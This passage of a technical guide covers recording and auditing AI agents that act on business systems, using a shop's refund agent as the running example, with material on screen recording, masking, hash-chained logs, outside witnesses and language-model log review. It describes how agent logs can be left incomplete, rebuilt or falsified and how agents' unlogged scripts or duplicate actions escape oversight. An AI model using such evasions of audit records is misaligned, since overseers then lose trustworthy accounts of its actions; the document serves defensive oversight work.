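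AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had left out work or changed a value, but they accepted a duplicate in six tasks. In one type of task, the agent has to request money from each colleague who hasn't paid for a dinner. The tests match new requests to the expected ones by recipient but don't count them, so the tests miss a second request to the same colleague. A reconciliation program makes the same mistake when it looks up refunds by order number. With an added check on the number of requests, and a similar one for the other type of task, the tests rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the correct runs.

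Agents also make this mistake when no one plants it. Among 249 published AppWorld baseline runs from 2024 that created a payment request, 29 repeated the same call, and 6 of those left two identical requests in the database. All 29 runs failed the tests.

WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser, checks for unrequested changes with a script that sets a flag in the page when the agent fills in a field the task didn't mention. Submitting the form loads a new page, which normally erases the flag. When Abrich graded 36 runs with unrequested changes after submission, all of them passed. A modified version that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 faulty runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

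Abrich designed the errors by hand after reading the tests' code, so the results show that the gaps exist but not how often agents make such errors. Abrich also runs a company that makes software for checking the effects of automated actions. Having a language model read the runs is a doubtful alternative. In one benchmark that Abrich cites, the model that found the most harmful side effects found only 24.1 percent of them.

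The shop can't compare its live database with one correct end state, because customers and employees keep changing it. It can still use the count check. A nightly query for orders whose total refunds exceed the price of the items reported broken would have found the 80 dollars refunded for 40 dollars of broken items on the evening of 5 October, before the customer wrote to complain.

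## Recording agents that operate a screen or a browser

Some agents issue refunds through the payment service's website, pressing the same buttons an employee would, because they have no refund tool to call. The log of their tool calls therefore contains clicks and keystrokes instead of refund calls.

### What the model receives and returns

In the simplest arrangement, the harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action such as "click at 640, 412" or "type 25". The harness carries out the action, takes another screenshot and repeats. Google describes this exchange for its Gemini models. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* has 17 operations for a whole desktop, including clicking, typing and zooming in on part of the screen.

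A browser agent can also work from the page's accessibility tree, a description that browsers produce for screen readers. The tree gives each element a role, such as button or link, and a name, which is usually its visible label. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, each element also has a reference such as `ref_2`, and the model can click an element by its reference instead of its coordinates.

The model can also write a program that operates the screen, an approach OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra. A single tool call can then contain many clicks, with loops and conditions.

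A recorded click at 640, 412 can't be interpreted without the screen it referred to, because that point might be a "Confirm refund" button on one page and "Delete customer" on the next. The investigator also needs the size of the image the model received. If the visible part of the page measures 1,920 by 1,200 pixels and the harness shrinks the screenshot to 1,280 by 800 before sending it, the harness has to multiply the model's coordinates by 1.5 and click at 960, 618. Anyone who looked for 640, 412 on the full-size page would find the wrong element.

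Element references, like screen coordinates, can't be interpreted without a record of the page. In Playwright, a widely used program for controlling browsers, a reference such as `e12` is unique only within one snapshot of the page and is valid only until the page changes. A log therefore needs the snapshot to show which element `e12` referred to.

Tool results add little to the record. Anthropic requires an image only in reply to a request for a screenshot or a zoom, and "OK" is enough for a click. That "OK" means the harness performed the click, not that it had the intended effect, such as issuing a refund. In OpenAI's interface, the status "completed" on a screen action means only that the model has finished writing the call, which the application still has to execute.

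### From a pixel to a refund

Suppose the agent uses the payment service's website to refund 25 dollars on order A-1077. To connect the last click with the refund, the harness would:

1. Save the screenshot that the model received, with its time and size.
2. Save the coordinates that the model returned and the ones the harness will use.
3. Ask the browser which element is at that point.
4. Save an intent record.
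5. Click, and record the requests that the browser sends next.
6. Save a second screenshot once the page has settled.

The finished record could look like this (the hashes are shortened):

```json
{
  "run_id": "run_5630",
  "call_id": "call_3Fw8",
  "operation_id": "refund-A-1077",
  "clicked_at": "2026-10-06T11:20:31.480Z",
  "window": { "app": "Chromium", "tab": "tab-2" },
  "page": "https://pay.example/orders/A-1077/refund",
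  "screen_before": { "image": "sha256:41d0…7a",
                     "taken_at": "2026-10-06T11:20:27.910Z",
                     "size": [1280, 800] },
  "click_proposed": [640, 412],
  "click_executed": [960, 618],
  "element": { "role": "button", "name": "Confirm refund" },
  "text_typed": null,
  "requests": [
    { "method": "POST", "url": "https://pay.example/api/refunds",
      "sent_at": "2026-10-06T11:20:31.522Z",
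      "body": { "order": "A-1077", "amount_cents": 2500 },
      "status": 201, "refund": "re_3520" }
  ],
  "screen_after": { "image": "sha256:c93b…12",
                    "taken_at": "2026-10-06T11:20:33.040Z",
                    "size": [1280, 800] }
}
```

In a browser, the function `elementFromPoint` returns the topmost element at a given position. If that element is the text inside a button, the harness has to move outwards to the button itself. For other desktop programs, the operating system's accessibility interface can often supply an element's role and name.

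The page address needs its own field because screenshots from a browser tool usually leave out the address bar, and a test version of a website can look identical to the live one. A program's name can also be misleading. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* has administrators identify a Mac application by its bundle identifier and most Windows programs by their verified publisher and product details, because a filename alone isn't enough. A log can record the same identifiers.

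Matching the click to its request takes some care, because a page also sends requests for advertising, usage statistics and updates. The request in the example left 42 milliseconds after the click, which suggests a link but doesn't prove it. The request also contains the order number, and browsers' debugging interfaces can report which part of the page's code started a request. The reply contains the refund number, re_3520, which the investigator can look up in the payment service's own records.

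The operator may have to set up this part of the recording separately. Anthropic's browser tool can read a page's network activity, but the function is off by default. Its output includes each request's method, address, status, type and timing, but not its body. A log with only this output would show that the agent had sent a request to the refunds address, but not whether the refund was for 25 dollars or 250.

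### What each kind of recording can prove

Five kinds of recording can support a step record. The sizes below are for an illustrative run of 200 steps over 20 minutes.

| Recording | What it is good evidence of | What it can miss | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | What the screen displayed at particular moments | Anything between them; the element behind a click | 120 MB |
| Video | The order of events, including brief pop-ups | The page address and the data that the page sent | 150 MB |
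| Accessibility trees | The role and name of each element | Layout, images and content with no entry in the tree | Up to 20 MB |
| Recorded page structure | The page's elements and how they changed | Other programs; pictures that the page draws itself | 12 MB |
| Network log | What the browser sent and how the server replied | What the screen displayed; later changes on the server | 4 MB |

The estimate for screenshots assumes two 300 KB images per step, so 200 steps produce 200 × 2 × 300 KB = 120 MB. The estimate for video assumes 1 megabit per second. The estimate for trees assumes two copies per step, each at Anthropic's suggested limit of 50,000 characters, though most would be shorter. Recorded page structure consists of a copy of the page's code and every later change to it, so software can rebuild the page as it was at any moment. Its estimate assumes 20 full copies of 500 KB each,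 plus 10 KB of changes per step. The estimate for the network log assumes 20 requests per step at 1 KB each, without their bodies.

Trees are small and easy to search, but they omit some content. Anthropic lists gaps for pages that draw their own graphics, remote desktops, long lists that load only in part, and frames from another website. Payment companies often put their card forms in such frames, so the tree may lack the fields an investigator wants. The name in a tree can also differ from the label on the screen, since a page's developer can set the two separately.

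The best record of the refund combines the screenshots, the element the model clicked and the network request. The screenshots show the information available to the model, and the request shows the instruction the browser sent to the payment service. The investigator still needs the payment service's records to confirm that the refund went through.

A thousand such runs a day would produce 120 GB of screenshots, or about 21.6 TB over 180 days. When nothing changes between two steps, the image taken after the first can also serve as the image before the second, which can save almost half the storage. But a blinking cursor or a clock can change an image's hash, so exact matching will find fewer duplicates than expected. The shop could instead keep all the images for two weeks, then delete all but those from steps that changed something. With ten such steps per run, the long-term archive would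 need 6 MB for each run.

### Reconstructing actions from a video

If the harness saved only a video, software could try to work out the actions afterwards. Bernal-Cárdenas, Cooper and colleagues (2020) tested this on phone apps in *Translating Video Recordings of Mobile App Usages into Replayable Scenarios*. Their program finds the marker that Android can draw wherever a finger touches the screen, classifies each touch as a tap, long press or swipe, and writes a script that repeats the actions. It reproduced about 89 percent of 175 test videos, which contained 3,534 actions from more than 80 apps.

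That is a good result for diagnosing bugs, where a developer can ask for another recording, but it would leave about one in nine disputed runs without a working reconstruction. Agents' recordings may also be harder to use, because a click that software sends to a browser doesn't always leave a pointer or marker in the image. A successful replay shows how someone could have reached the final screen, but it doesn't prove that the original click sent only one refund request. The harness has the details of each action when it performs it, so saving them then takes less work and is more reliable than reconstructing them from a recording.

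### When the page changes before the click

The page can change while the harness waits for the model's reply. For example, a notice might appear at the top of a refund page and push everything down, so that "Refund whole order" is where "Confirm refund" was. The model chose the right button in the screenshot, and the harness clicked the position the model gave, but the agent refunded the whole order.

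In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent opens the details of a parcel pickup. The program allows only a left click inside one control. It checks the position when it approves the action and again immediately before the click, because the page may have changed after approval. If the control has moved, the program reports an error and doesn't click.

References handle movement better, because an element keeps its reference when the layout shifts. If the page has changed too much, Playwright can't find the reference in the current snapshot and returns an error. Anthropic's service can't detect an outdated reference, so the developer's software has to. The log should include these errors, because a run with many of them suggests that the model was working from old versions of the page.

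Neither method detects a change in what the button would do if the button itself stays the same. If an employee changed the refund from 25 to 75 dollars in another window, the page might update the amount while the button kept its position, name and reference. For serious steps, the harness should therefore read the amount again just before clicking and save a screenshot from that moment alongside the one the model received. An investigator who had only the later screenshot would think the model had seen 75 dollars and confirmed it anyway.

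A slow page can cause a double refund. The agent clicks "Confirm refund", the harness takes a screenshot half a second later, and the button is still there, so the agent treats the click as missed and tries again. The screenshots could suggest that the first click missed, but the network log would contain two requests. The harness usually can't attach an idempotency key to a click, so unless the website blocks duplicate refunds itself, the harness should check for an existing refund before it lets the agent click again.

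### Changes without a button

Many web pages save changes as the user types. Suppose the shop's order page has a discount field that saves its contents after a one-second pause. The agent types "1", pauses, adds "5", sees that it has opened the wrong order and presses "Cancel". The page closes, but the order, which briefly had a 1 percent discount, now has a 15 percent discount.

A log that treated only button presses as changes would miss both updates to the order, and the last button press it recorded would be "Cancel". The network log would contain the two requests that made the updates. The harness can watch for such requests after every action, including typing and scrolling, and correct the step's label when it finds one. It also has to watch for a few seconds after the agent's last action, because the page may save after the final screenshot.

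Autosave can also send information before a supervisor has approved it, if the harness asks for approval only when the agent is about to press "Submit". OpenAI tells developers to treat typing sensitive information into a form as sending it.

### Several actions in one operation

To enter the refund, the agent may click the amount field, select the old value, type "25", press Tab and click "Confirm refund". These five actions make up one refund. Each action should have its own entry, and all five entries should share an operation ID, like `refund-A-1077` in the example. The investigator can then count operations and still see the step where the agent typed the wrong amount.

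Anthropic's models can return several actions in one response. The harness runs them in order, stops at the first failure and gives the model a standard message beginning "Not executed" for each remaining action. The log should use a separate status for those actions, since "failed" would suggest that the harness tried them. Anthropic also advises developers who require approvals to check before each action in the batch, because one response can contain a complete operation.

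A program written by the model can issue refunds without the harness recording them, as `close_day.py` did. If it clicked "Confirm refund" for twelve orders in a loop, the harness might record only one tool call and one final screenshot. To record each step, the developer has to put the logging code inside the functions that click and type, so that it runs every time the program calls them. The developer also has to restrict the program to those functions, because it could otherwise send a request directly to the website without being logged.

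### When a person takes over

Agents often hand control of the screen to a person for a login, a payment or a page the agent can't handle. A user can take over ChatGPT's cloud browser from a phone or computer, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* states that ChatGPT agent, an older product, captured no screenshots while the user was in control.

This protects passwords but leaves a gap in the evidence. Suppose an employee takes over to log in, also issues a refund, and then hands the browser back. The agent and the employee share a session, so the payment service will attribute everything to the same account. If the log has no entry for the handover, the next screenshot will show a refund that the agent appears to have made.

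The harness should record when the person took control and gave it back, who they were, and the page address at both moments. It can also log the method, address and time of each request without saving the request's contents, as long as it removes any tokens from the address. In this example, the log would show that the refund request was sent between the two handovers. Comparing the order before and after would show the amount, and the password would never enter the log.

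### Passwords and other people's data on the screen

The text of a typing action may be a password. Before typing, the harness can check which field has the cursor and, if it's a password field, save a marker in place of the text. It shouldn't rely on the dots on the screen to hide the password, because a recording of the page's structure may contain the actual characters, and so may the request that submits the form. ChatGPT's cloud browser avoids part of the problem by sending the username and password from a separate form straight to the remote browser. OpenAI says the model doesn't see them and ChatGPT doesn't store them.

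Other people's data is harder to avoid recording. An agent looking for one customer may open a list of 50, and all their names and addresses end up in the screenshot. On a desktop, a message notification can appear at any time. Harmonic Security's *Securing ChatGPT Work* warns that an agent may also access the clipboard and websites where the user is already logged in.

It helps to give the agent a separate desktop, close other programs and open a single order directly instead of searching a list. After that, the harness can mask what remains before it stores the image:

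- In a browser, it can get the position of each sensitive field from the page's structure and cover that area. The page has to stay still while it does so. If the page scrolls between the measurement and the screenshot, the black box will cover the wrong line.
- In other programs, it can use text recognition to find names and numbers in the image. This works without access to the program's structure, but the software may misread small or unusual text.
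- It can save only the part of the screen around the element that the agent clicked. This leaves out the most personal data, but also the warning at the top of the page that the agent ignored.

Solid boxes are safer than blurring, because software can sometimes recover blurred text. The harness should apply the same masks to the tree, the page structure and the network log, or the covered address will still be readable there. It should also record where each mask is and why it was added, so that nobody mistakes it for part of the page.

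### How often masking fails

The accuracy of a text scanner says little about how well it will work on screenshots, because text recognition adds errors of its own. Suppose the recognition software reads 99 percent of characters correctly and its errors are independent. It would then read a 16-digit card number without a mistake with probability

0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85.

A detector that needed all 16 digits to be right would miss the number in 15 percent of images. If the number appeared in ten different screenshots and errors were independent, the chance that at least one stayed uncovered would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 percent. In practice, errors aren't independent, because the software usually reads identical images the same way and does worse on small or pale text. A detector that accepts one or two wrong digits will miss fewer numbers but cover more order numbers by mistake.

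The shop can measure this on its own screens. It could invent 100 customers, let the agent work through their orders, and search the stored images for their names, addresses and card numbers. People should also check a sample by eye, since a search that used the same text recognition would miss the same details. The shop should report the share of customers with at least one readable detail as well as the share of details covered. A system that covers 99 percent of 10,000 details still leaves 100 readable, and those could belong to 100 different people.

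### What the products keep

An operator who relies on a product's built-in recording should check its settings before the first dispute. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic handle screen data quite differently:

| Product | Screen data | How long | Administrators' logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use in Microsoft Copilot Studio | Screenshots, action types, coordinates and times | 7 days by default for the detailed log | Available in Microsoft Purview if the operator turns this on |
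| ChatGPT agent (retired) | Screenshots and browsing history | Until the user deleted the chat, then up to 90 days | Conversations, but not individual actions |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Follows the user's data settings | OpenAI's guide gives no separate period | Not covered in the guide |
| Anthropic's computer and browser tools | Runs on the operator's own systems | The operator decides for its own copy | The operator has to build them |

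Copilot Studio is Microsoft's software for building agents. Its computer use feature left preview on 26 May 2026, according to Collab365's *Computer-using agents add a new audit surface for admins*. The feature has the most detailed built-in record of the four. An investigator can step through the screenshots of a run and see the coordinates and time of each action, the websites and programs involved, and the credentials the agent used. The fields Microsoft lists don't include the element's role and name or the network requests. The replay could therefore show a click on "Confirm refund" and a confirmation page without showing whether the browser sent one request or two, although Microsoft presents it as an exact record of what the agent saw and did.

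The 7-day default would cover the shop's customer who complained after two days, but not one who waited for a monthly bank statement. It is far shorter than the six months the AI Act will require for a high-risk system, such as the agent that screens job applications. Microsoft lets operators choose a longer period or keep the logs forever.

Microsoft lets an operator choose "Data without screenshots" for the detailed log, but notes that the agent's transcripts still include screenshots. Someone who changed only that setting might wrongly believe that no images were kept. Auditors may also have trouble getting access. In slides from April 2026, Microsoft said that only the agent's owner could open the screenshots and messages in the agent's history.

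Logs of administrators' actions can also omit changes to the recording itself. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering Agent Logging Gaps In Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Copilot Studio failed to log four types of administrative event, including some that concerned logging, from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but in March 2026 two of the four types were sometimes missing again. An operator could check for unlogged changes by saving a copy of the settings every day and comparing it with the previous day's copy.

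OpenAI's logs for business customers tend to focus on conversations. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI said the compliance logs included conversations with the agent but not its use of the virtual computer. For the programming agent Codex, which can also operate browsers and desktop programs, OpenAI's *Governance* lists prompts, responses, identifiers and token use among the exports, but not clicks or screenshots. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes broader logs for another type of agent, with events for triggers, connectors and memory. These logs may deliver the same event more than once, so anyone counting actions has to remove duplicates by event ID first.

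OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for 30 days, and customers who need them longer must download them continuously. Developers who build their own agents on OpenAI's models can set `store` to false, but OpenAI says this doesn't stop all retention.

With Anthropic's tools, the browser or desktop runs on systems the developer controls, and Anthropic receives page content only in the results the developer's software returns. Companies can also arrange zero data retention with Anthropic, which then generally doesn't store their requests and replies. Anthropic lists computer use as eligible, except with certain models. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, isn't available inside Claude Code for organisations that have zero data retention there. A company with zero retention should save its own screenshots and step records from the first run, because Anthropic may have no copy to provide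 later.

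## Checking that the record is complete and unaltered

Anyone who receives the shop's log, such as an auditor or a customer's lawyer, has to ask whether anyone has changed the entries since the harness saved them (integrity) and whether every relevant action has an entry (completeness).

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a log that has a valid signature but may be incomplete. A firm's agent keeps a signed log that lists three e-mails with attachments to outside addresses, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. Rechecking the signature can't show whether the agent sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log lost an entry, or a person used the same account.

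### A chain of three entries

The usual protection for integrity is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) writes this as

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁),

where *r*ᵢ is entry number *i*, ‖ means joining two pieces of data, and *H* is the hash function. The chain needs a fixed starting value, *h*₀. In halo-record, the open-source package by Brian Kuan, this is a row of 64 zeros. Part of the refund run could look like this (the hashes are invented and shortened):

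| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund 40 dollars | `0000…00` | `3fa1…d2` |
| 2 | Add a note to the customer record | `3fa1…d2` | `b07c…4e` |
| 3 | Send the confirmation | `b07c…4e` | `91de…08` |

If someone changes the 40 to 4, the hash of entry 1 no longer matches its content. If they correct that hash, it no longer matches the copy in entry 2, so they would have to correct every later entry too. Deleting entry 2 leaves entry 3 pointing to a hash that no other entry has. The last entry has the least protection, because nothing after it depends on its hash.

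The same entry has to produce the same bytes every time, or the check will raise false alarms. JSON allows a program to reorder the fields or write 40 as 40.0, and either would change the hash. Halo-record's documentation therefore specifies a standard way of writing JSON before hashing it. Changes to the log's format can also cause false alarms. According to the documentation of *waxseal*, another logging package, one company began hashing additional fields without marking the change, and every older entry then failed verification. Each entry should therefore include the version of the rules used to hash it.

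### Dropping entries and recomputing the chain

Anyone who controls the whole log can rebuild it, because the hashing method is public and requires no secret. If the shop has 120 entries and wants to hide five, it can delete them, recompute the later hashes and present a valid chain of 115.

Kuan wrote in *Show HN*, his post announcing halo-record on the forum Hacker News, that a self-held chain proves that nobody edited the entries but not that none is missing. A reader asked why the holder couldn't edit an entry and then recompute everything. The objection is correct, because an unkeyed chain protects only against someone who can alter part of the log but can't replace all of it. Kuan replied to a follow-up that the real protection comes from regularly publishing checkpoints.

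### What an outside witness can prove

A witness is someone outside the operator's control who stores the number of entries and the latest hash at regular intervals. Halo-record can send these to a witness without sending any of the log's content.

Suppose at 18:00 the witness stores the number 120 and the hash of entry 120. If the shop later presents a log that ends at entry 115, at least five entries are missing. If it adds five invented entries to get back to 120, the hash of entry 120 won't match the stored one. By the time of the audit the log may have grown to 131 entries, so the auditor checks whether entry 120 still has the hash that the witness stored.

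Comparing counts alone is a poor way to check a log that is still growing. *ADR-034*, a design note for an add-on to the website software TYPO3, describes an earlier version that compared row counts and wrongly reported deletions whenever a new entry arrived during the check. The fixed version stores the hash of one known entry and confirms that the entry still exists with that hash.

Halo-record's witness has several limits:

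- If the witness stores a hash every hour, the shop can still change up to an hour's entries before the next one. A missing checkpoint is at least visible.
- A witness that the shop runs itself proves nothing to a customer, as Help Net Security points out. One forum reader complained that no well-known organisation hosts a witness, and Kuan agreed that somebody outside the vendor has to fill the gap.
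- The package runs inside the agent's own program, so anyone who controls that program can stop it from recording.

The last limit matters most. A witness can only reveal the loss of an entry that existed at a checkpoint, although Halo-record's documentation says it gives a "completeness verdict". If the agent sends an e-mail and never records it, the count and hash still match the incomplete log.

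In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) compare other places to keep such checkpoints. They consider a hash chain in write-once storage enough for an internal audit. Two companies that have agreed on an auditor can use a timestamping service or a public log of hashes. *Agent Flight Recorder* recommends a public blockchain only when the parties have no intermediary they both trust. In the prototype, publishing one hash for every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, so price is unlikely to determine the choice. The paper also states that completeness is not one of its goals.

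### Signatures and separate storage

A chain of keyed hashes is harder for an attacker to rebuild without the secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that such a chain exposed all 500 attempts to tamper with ten-entry logs, including attempts to delete, reorder and forge entries. The experiment assumed that the attacker didn't have the key, so it mainly shows that the software works as designed. An auditor needs the key to verify the chain and could also use it to forge entries.

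Digital signatures avoid that problem because one key signs the entries and a different, public key verifies them. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed internet standard for agent logs, requires hash chaining and makes signatures optional. A signature shows that someone with the signing key approved the entry. If the shop holds the key, it can rebuild its log and sign it again, so a signature doesn't replace an outside witness.

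The signing key and the log should both be out of the agent's reach. A sensible arrangement is:

1. Send entries to a logging service on another machine.
2. Let the harness's account add entries but not change or delete them.
3. Run the agent's tools under a different account, with no access to the logging service.
4. Keep the signing key on the logging machine.
5. Copy finished entries to write-once storage, which blocks changes until a set date.

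A good test of the third step is to use the agent's account to try to delete an entry. An administrator of the logging machine may still be able to rebuild recent entries, so the checkpoints have to go to somebody else.

### Deleting content without breaking the chain

Removing an entry from a chain breaks the link to the next one, so a chain can conflict with deletion schedules and requests to erase personal data. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by using a split record like the one described earlier and chaining only the short entries. The shop can then delete an e-mail's text without breaking the chain.

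For short values such as phone numbers, the shop should add a long random value before hashing. It should store the random value with the content and delete both together, so that nobody can test guesses against the remaining hash. The short entry also needs a deletion date, since it may still identify the customer.

When that date arrives, the shop can delete the oldest part of the chain up to a witnessed entry. If the witness stored the hash of entry 5,000, the remaining log begins with entry 5,001, which contains that hash. An auditor can then confirm where the shop cut the chain. The shop should also log who deleted the entries and under which rule.

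### When a valid chain contains a false record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what a harness's own hash chain proves. They modified a programming agent's harness to write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, because the harness had computed it over the false entries.

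Records can be incomplete even if nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model proposed several in one reply, the unmodified harness rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

Zhao proves that better protection of the same log can't solve this problem. Two versions of March could produce identical agent logs, with identical signatures and witnessed hashes. In one, the agent sent three e-mails, all with permission. In the other, it also sent a fourth without permission and didn't record it. Any check that uses only the agent's log must give the same result for both, so it can never confirm that every e-mail had permission. Disproving that claim is easier, because one unauthorised e-mail is enough if the separate record of permissions is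 complete.

Dai and colleagues therefore kept a second record, outside the harness, of the traffic between the harness and the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. The harness had no permission to write to this record, and the harness's only network connection went through the recorder. A program compared the record with the harness's own log to find entries that appeared in only one of them.

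In a test on 84 runs, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, the program found 64 of 66 planted alterations. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, and it correctly reported calls that SWE-agent had dropped. The model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls matched the second record exactly.

The result depends heavily on the rules. In an earlier test that allowed only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, the program flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these alarms came from the last tool output of a run, which never goes back to the model and so isn't in the recorded traffic. An operator should expect to spend time on such exceptions before the alarms are useful.

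### A reconstruction test with 100 actions

None of these measures tells the shop how complete its own log is. It can find out with a scripted test:

1. Prepare 100 actions on test accounts, including failures, retries, blocked calls and crashes. Count every request and every blocked proposal as one action.
2. Let a small program stand in for the model and propose the prepared calls, so that the agent can't depart from the script. Stop the harness at different points during some calls, such as before and after it sends the request.
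3. Keep a reference list from the script and the test services, where the reader of the log can't see it.
4. Give the finished log, after redaction and shortening, to someone who neither wrote nor ran the script. Ask them to list what the agent requested, what came back and what changed. They may answer "can't tell".
5. Have another person compare the answers with the reference list, counting missing actions, wrong details and actions that never happened.

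The result might be:

| Type of action | In the script | In the log |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reads | 40 | 40 |
| Ordinary changes | 20 | 20 |
| Failed calls | 10 | 10 |
| Retries | 10 | 8 |
| Blocked calls | 10 | 10 |
| Calls interrupted by a crash | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 94 |

Action coverage is 0.94. The Wilson formula, a standard way of estimating the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a 95 percent interval of

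(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* = 0.94, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96. The interval runs from about 0.88 to 0.97. Even if all 100 actions appeared, the lower end would be only 0.96. The shop would need about 380 actions without a single omission to raise it to 0.99.

The interval is calculated as if the script were a random sample of the agent's work, but crashes are far more common in the script than in real use. The omissions are concentrated among the crashes and retries. Coverage of interrupted calls is 0.6, with an interval from about 0.31 to 0.83. The shop should fix the logging of interrupted calls and rerun the test rather than report 0.94 as the coverage of its daily log.

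Record fidelity needs its own score. Suppose each action needs six fields, and 47 of the 94 logged actions lack only the change of state. The reader can recover 517 of 564 fields, so fidelity is 0.92, even though nobody can tell what half of the logged actions changed.

Zhao proposes a harder version of the test, which has not yet been tried. The tester plants known violations, then deletes some fields or entries and re-signs the shortened log. The reader gains credit for recognising that the evidence is insufficient and loses credit for reporting a violation that the remaining records don't prove.

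### Checks that keep running

A new tool or software update can break the log the day after a successful test. Some checks should therefore run every day:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Look for gaps in sequence numbers | Entries lost after they received a number | Actions that never reached the recorder |
| List intent records with no outcome after an hour | Crashes and failed writes | Calls that had no intent record |
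| Compare totals with the services' own logs | Unlogged tools and hidden retries | Errors that cancel out |
| Plant fake secrets and search for them | Broken redaction | Kinds of secret that nobody planted |
| Run one harmless test call per tool | A recorder that has stopped working | Faults that affect only some calls |

*HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording groups of agents, numbers entries separately for each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents, so a missing number shows which kind of entry is absent. This works only for channels that pass through a recorder, and someone who rebuilds the whole log can renumber the entries.

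An absent entry can also mean that nothing happened. If a refund has no approval entry, the harness may have skipped the approval or failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase. Entries such as "approval check started" and "approval check ended: not required" are clearer than no entry.

### Reading large logs with language models

Few people can read thousands of entries, so investigators increasingly use language models to read them, as Hugging Face did. Dai and colleagues gave three models records of programming runs, and the models identified the fault correctly in 74 to 91 percent of cases, compared with at most 17 percent when they were given only the final code.

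They were much worse at noticing that someone had altered a record. The researchers made one careful change to each of 115 records and showed readers the altered and original versions separately:

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

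Gemini scored high, but it also wrongly flagged two in five originals. Newer models may do better, but no reader can recover an action from a log that contains no trace of it.

Models also report things that aren't in the log. Between 4 and 15 percent of the passages that the three models quoted didn't appear in the material. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends making the model cite line numbers, which reduces these false claims and helps people check the rest. The shop can require an entry number and an exact quotation for every finding, and use an ordinary program to confirm that the quotation appears in that entry.

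An accurate quotation can still repeat a false entry. When Dai and colleagues asked what had happened in the 14 runs with an invented sentence, Claude quoted the sentence as the agent's own report every time. All three models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own words. A finding about a refund should therefore cite the payment service's entry as well as the agent's message.

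Some questions can be answered without a language model. In synthetic tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, queries on structured fields for policy checks and delegated tasks returned only correct results. With a plain text search, only 1.3 and 7.7 percent of the results were relevant, respectively. A database query is better for finding refunds above 100 dollars with no approval. A model is more useful when the wording varies, such as when looking for runs where a customer talked the agent into breaking the refund policy.

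In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) advise searching broadly for rare and serious events, such as deleted databases. Missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm, and people can quickly dismiss the false alarms because there are few cases to check. Kirgis and colleagues also advise testing the model's labels against human judgements on logs not used to develop its instructions, and reporting precision and recall.

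Dubois and colleagues advise splitting long logs into smaller parts, because models often overlook details in long texts. The parts should overlap, because otherwise a refund and the place where its approval should appear may end up in different parts. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the runs that the model did not flag. If they read 300 and find no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, or 100 missed cases among 10,000 unflagged runs. The shop can measure recall more directly by adding test runs with known violations to the logs and counting how many the model finds.
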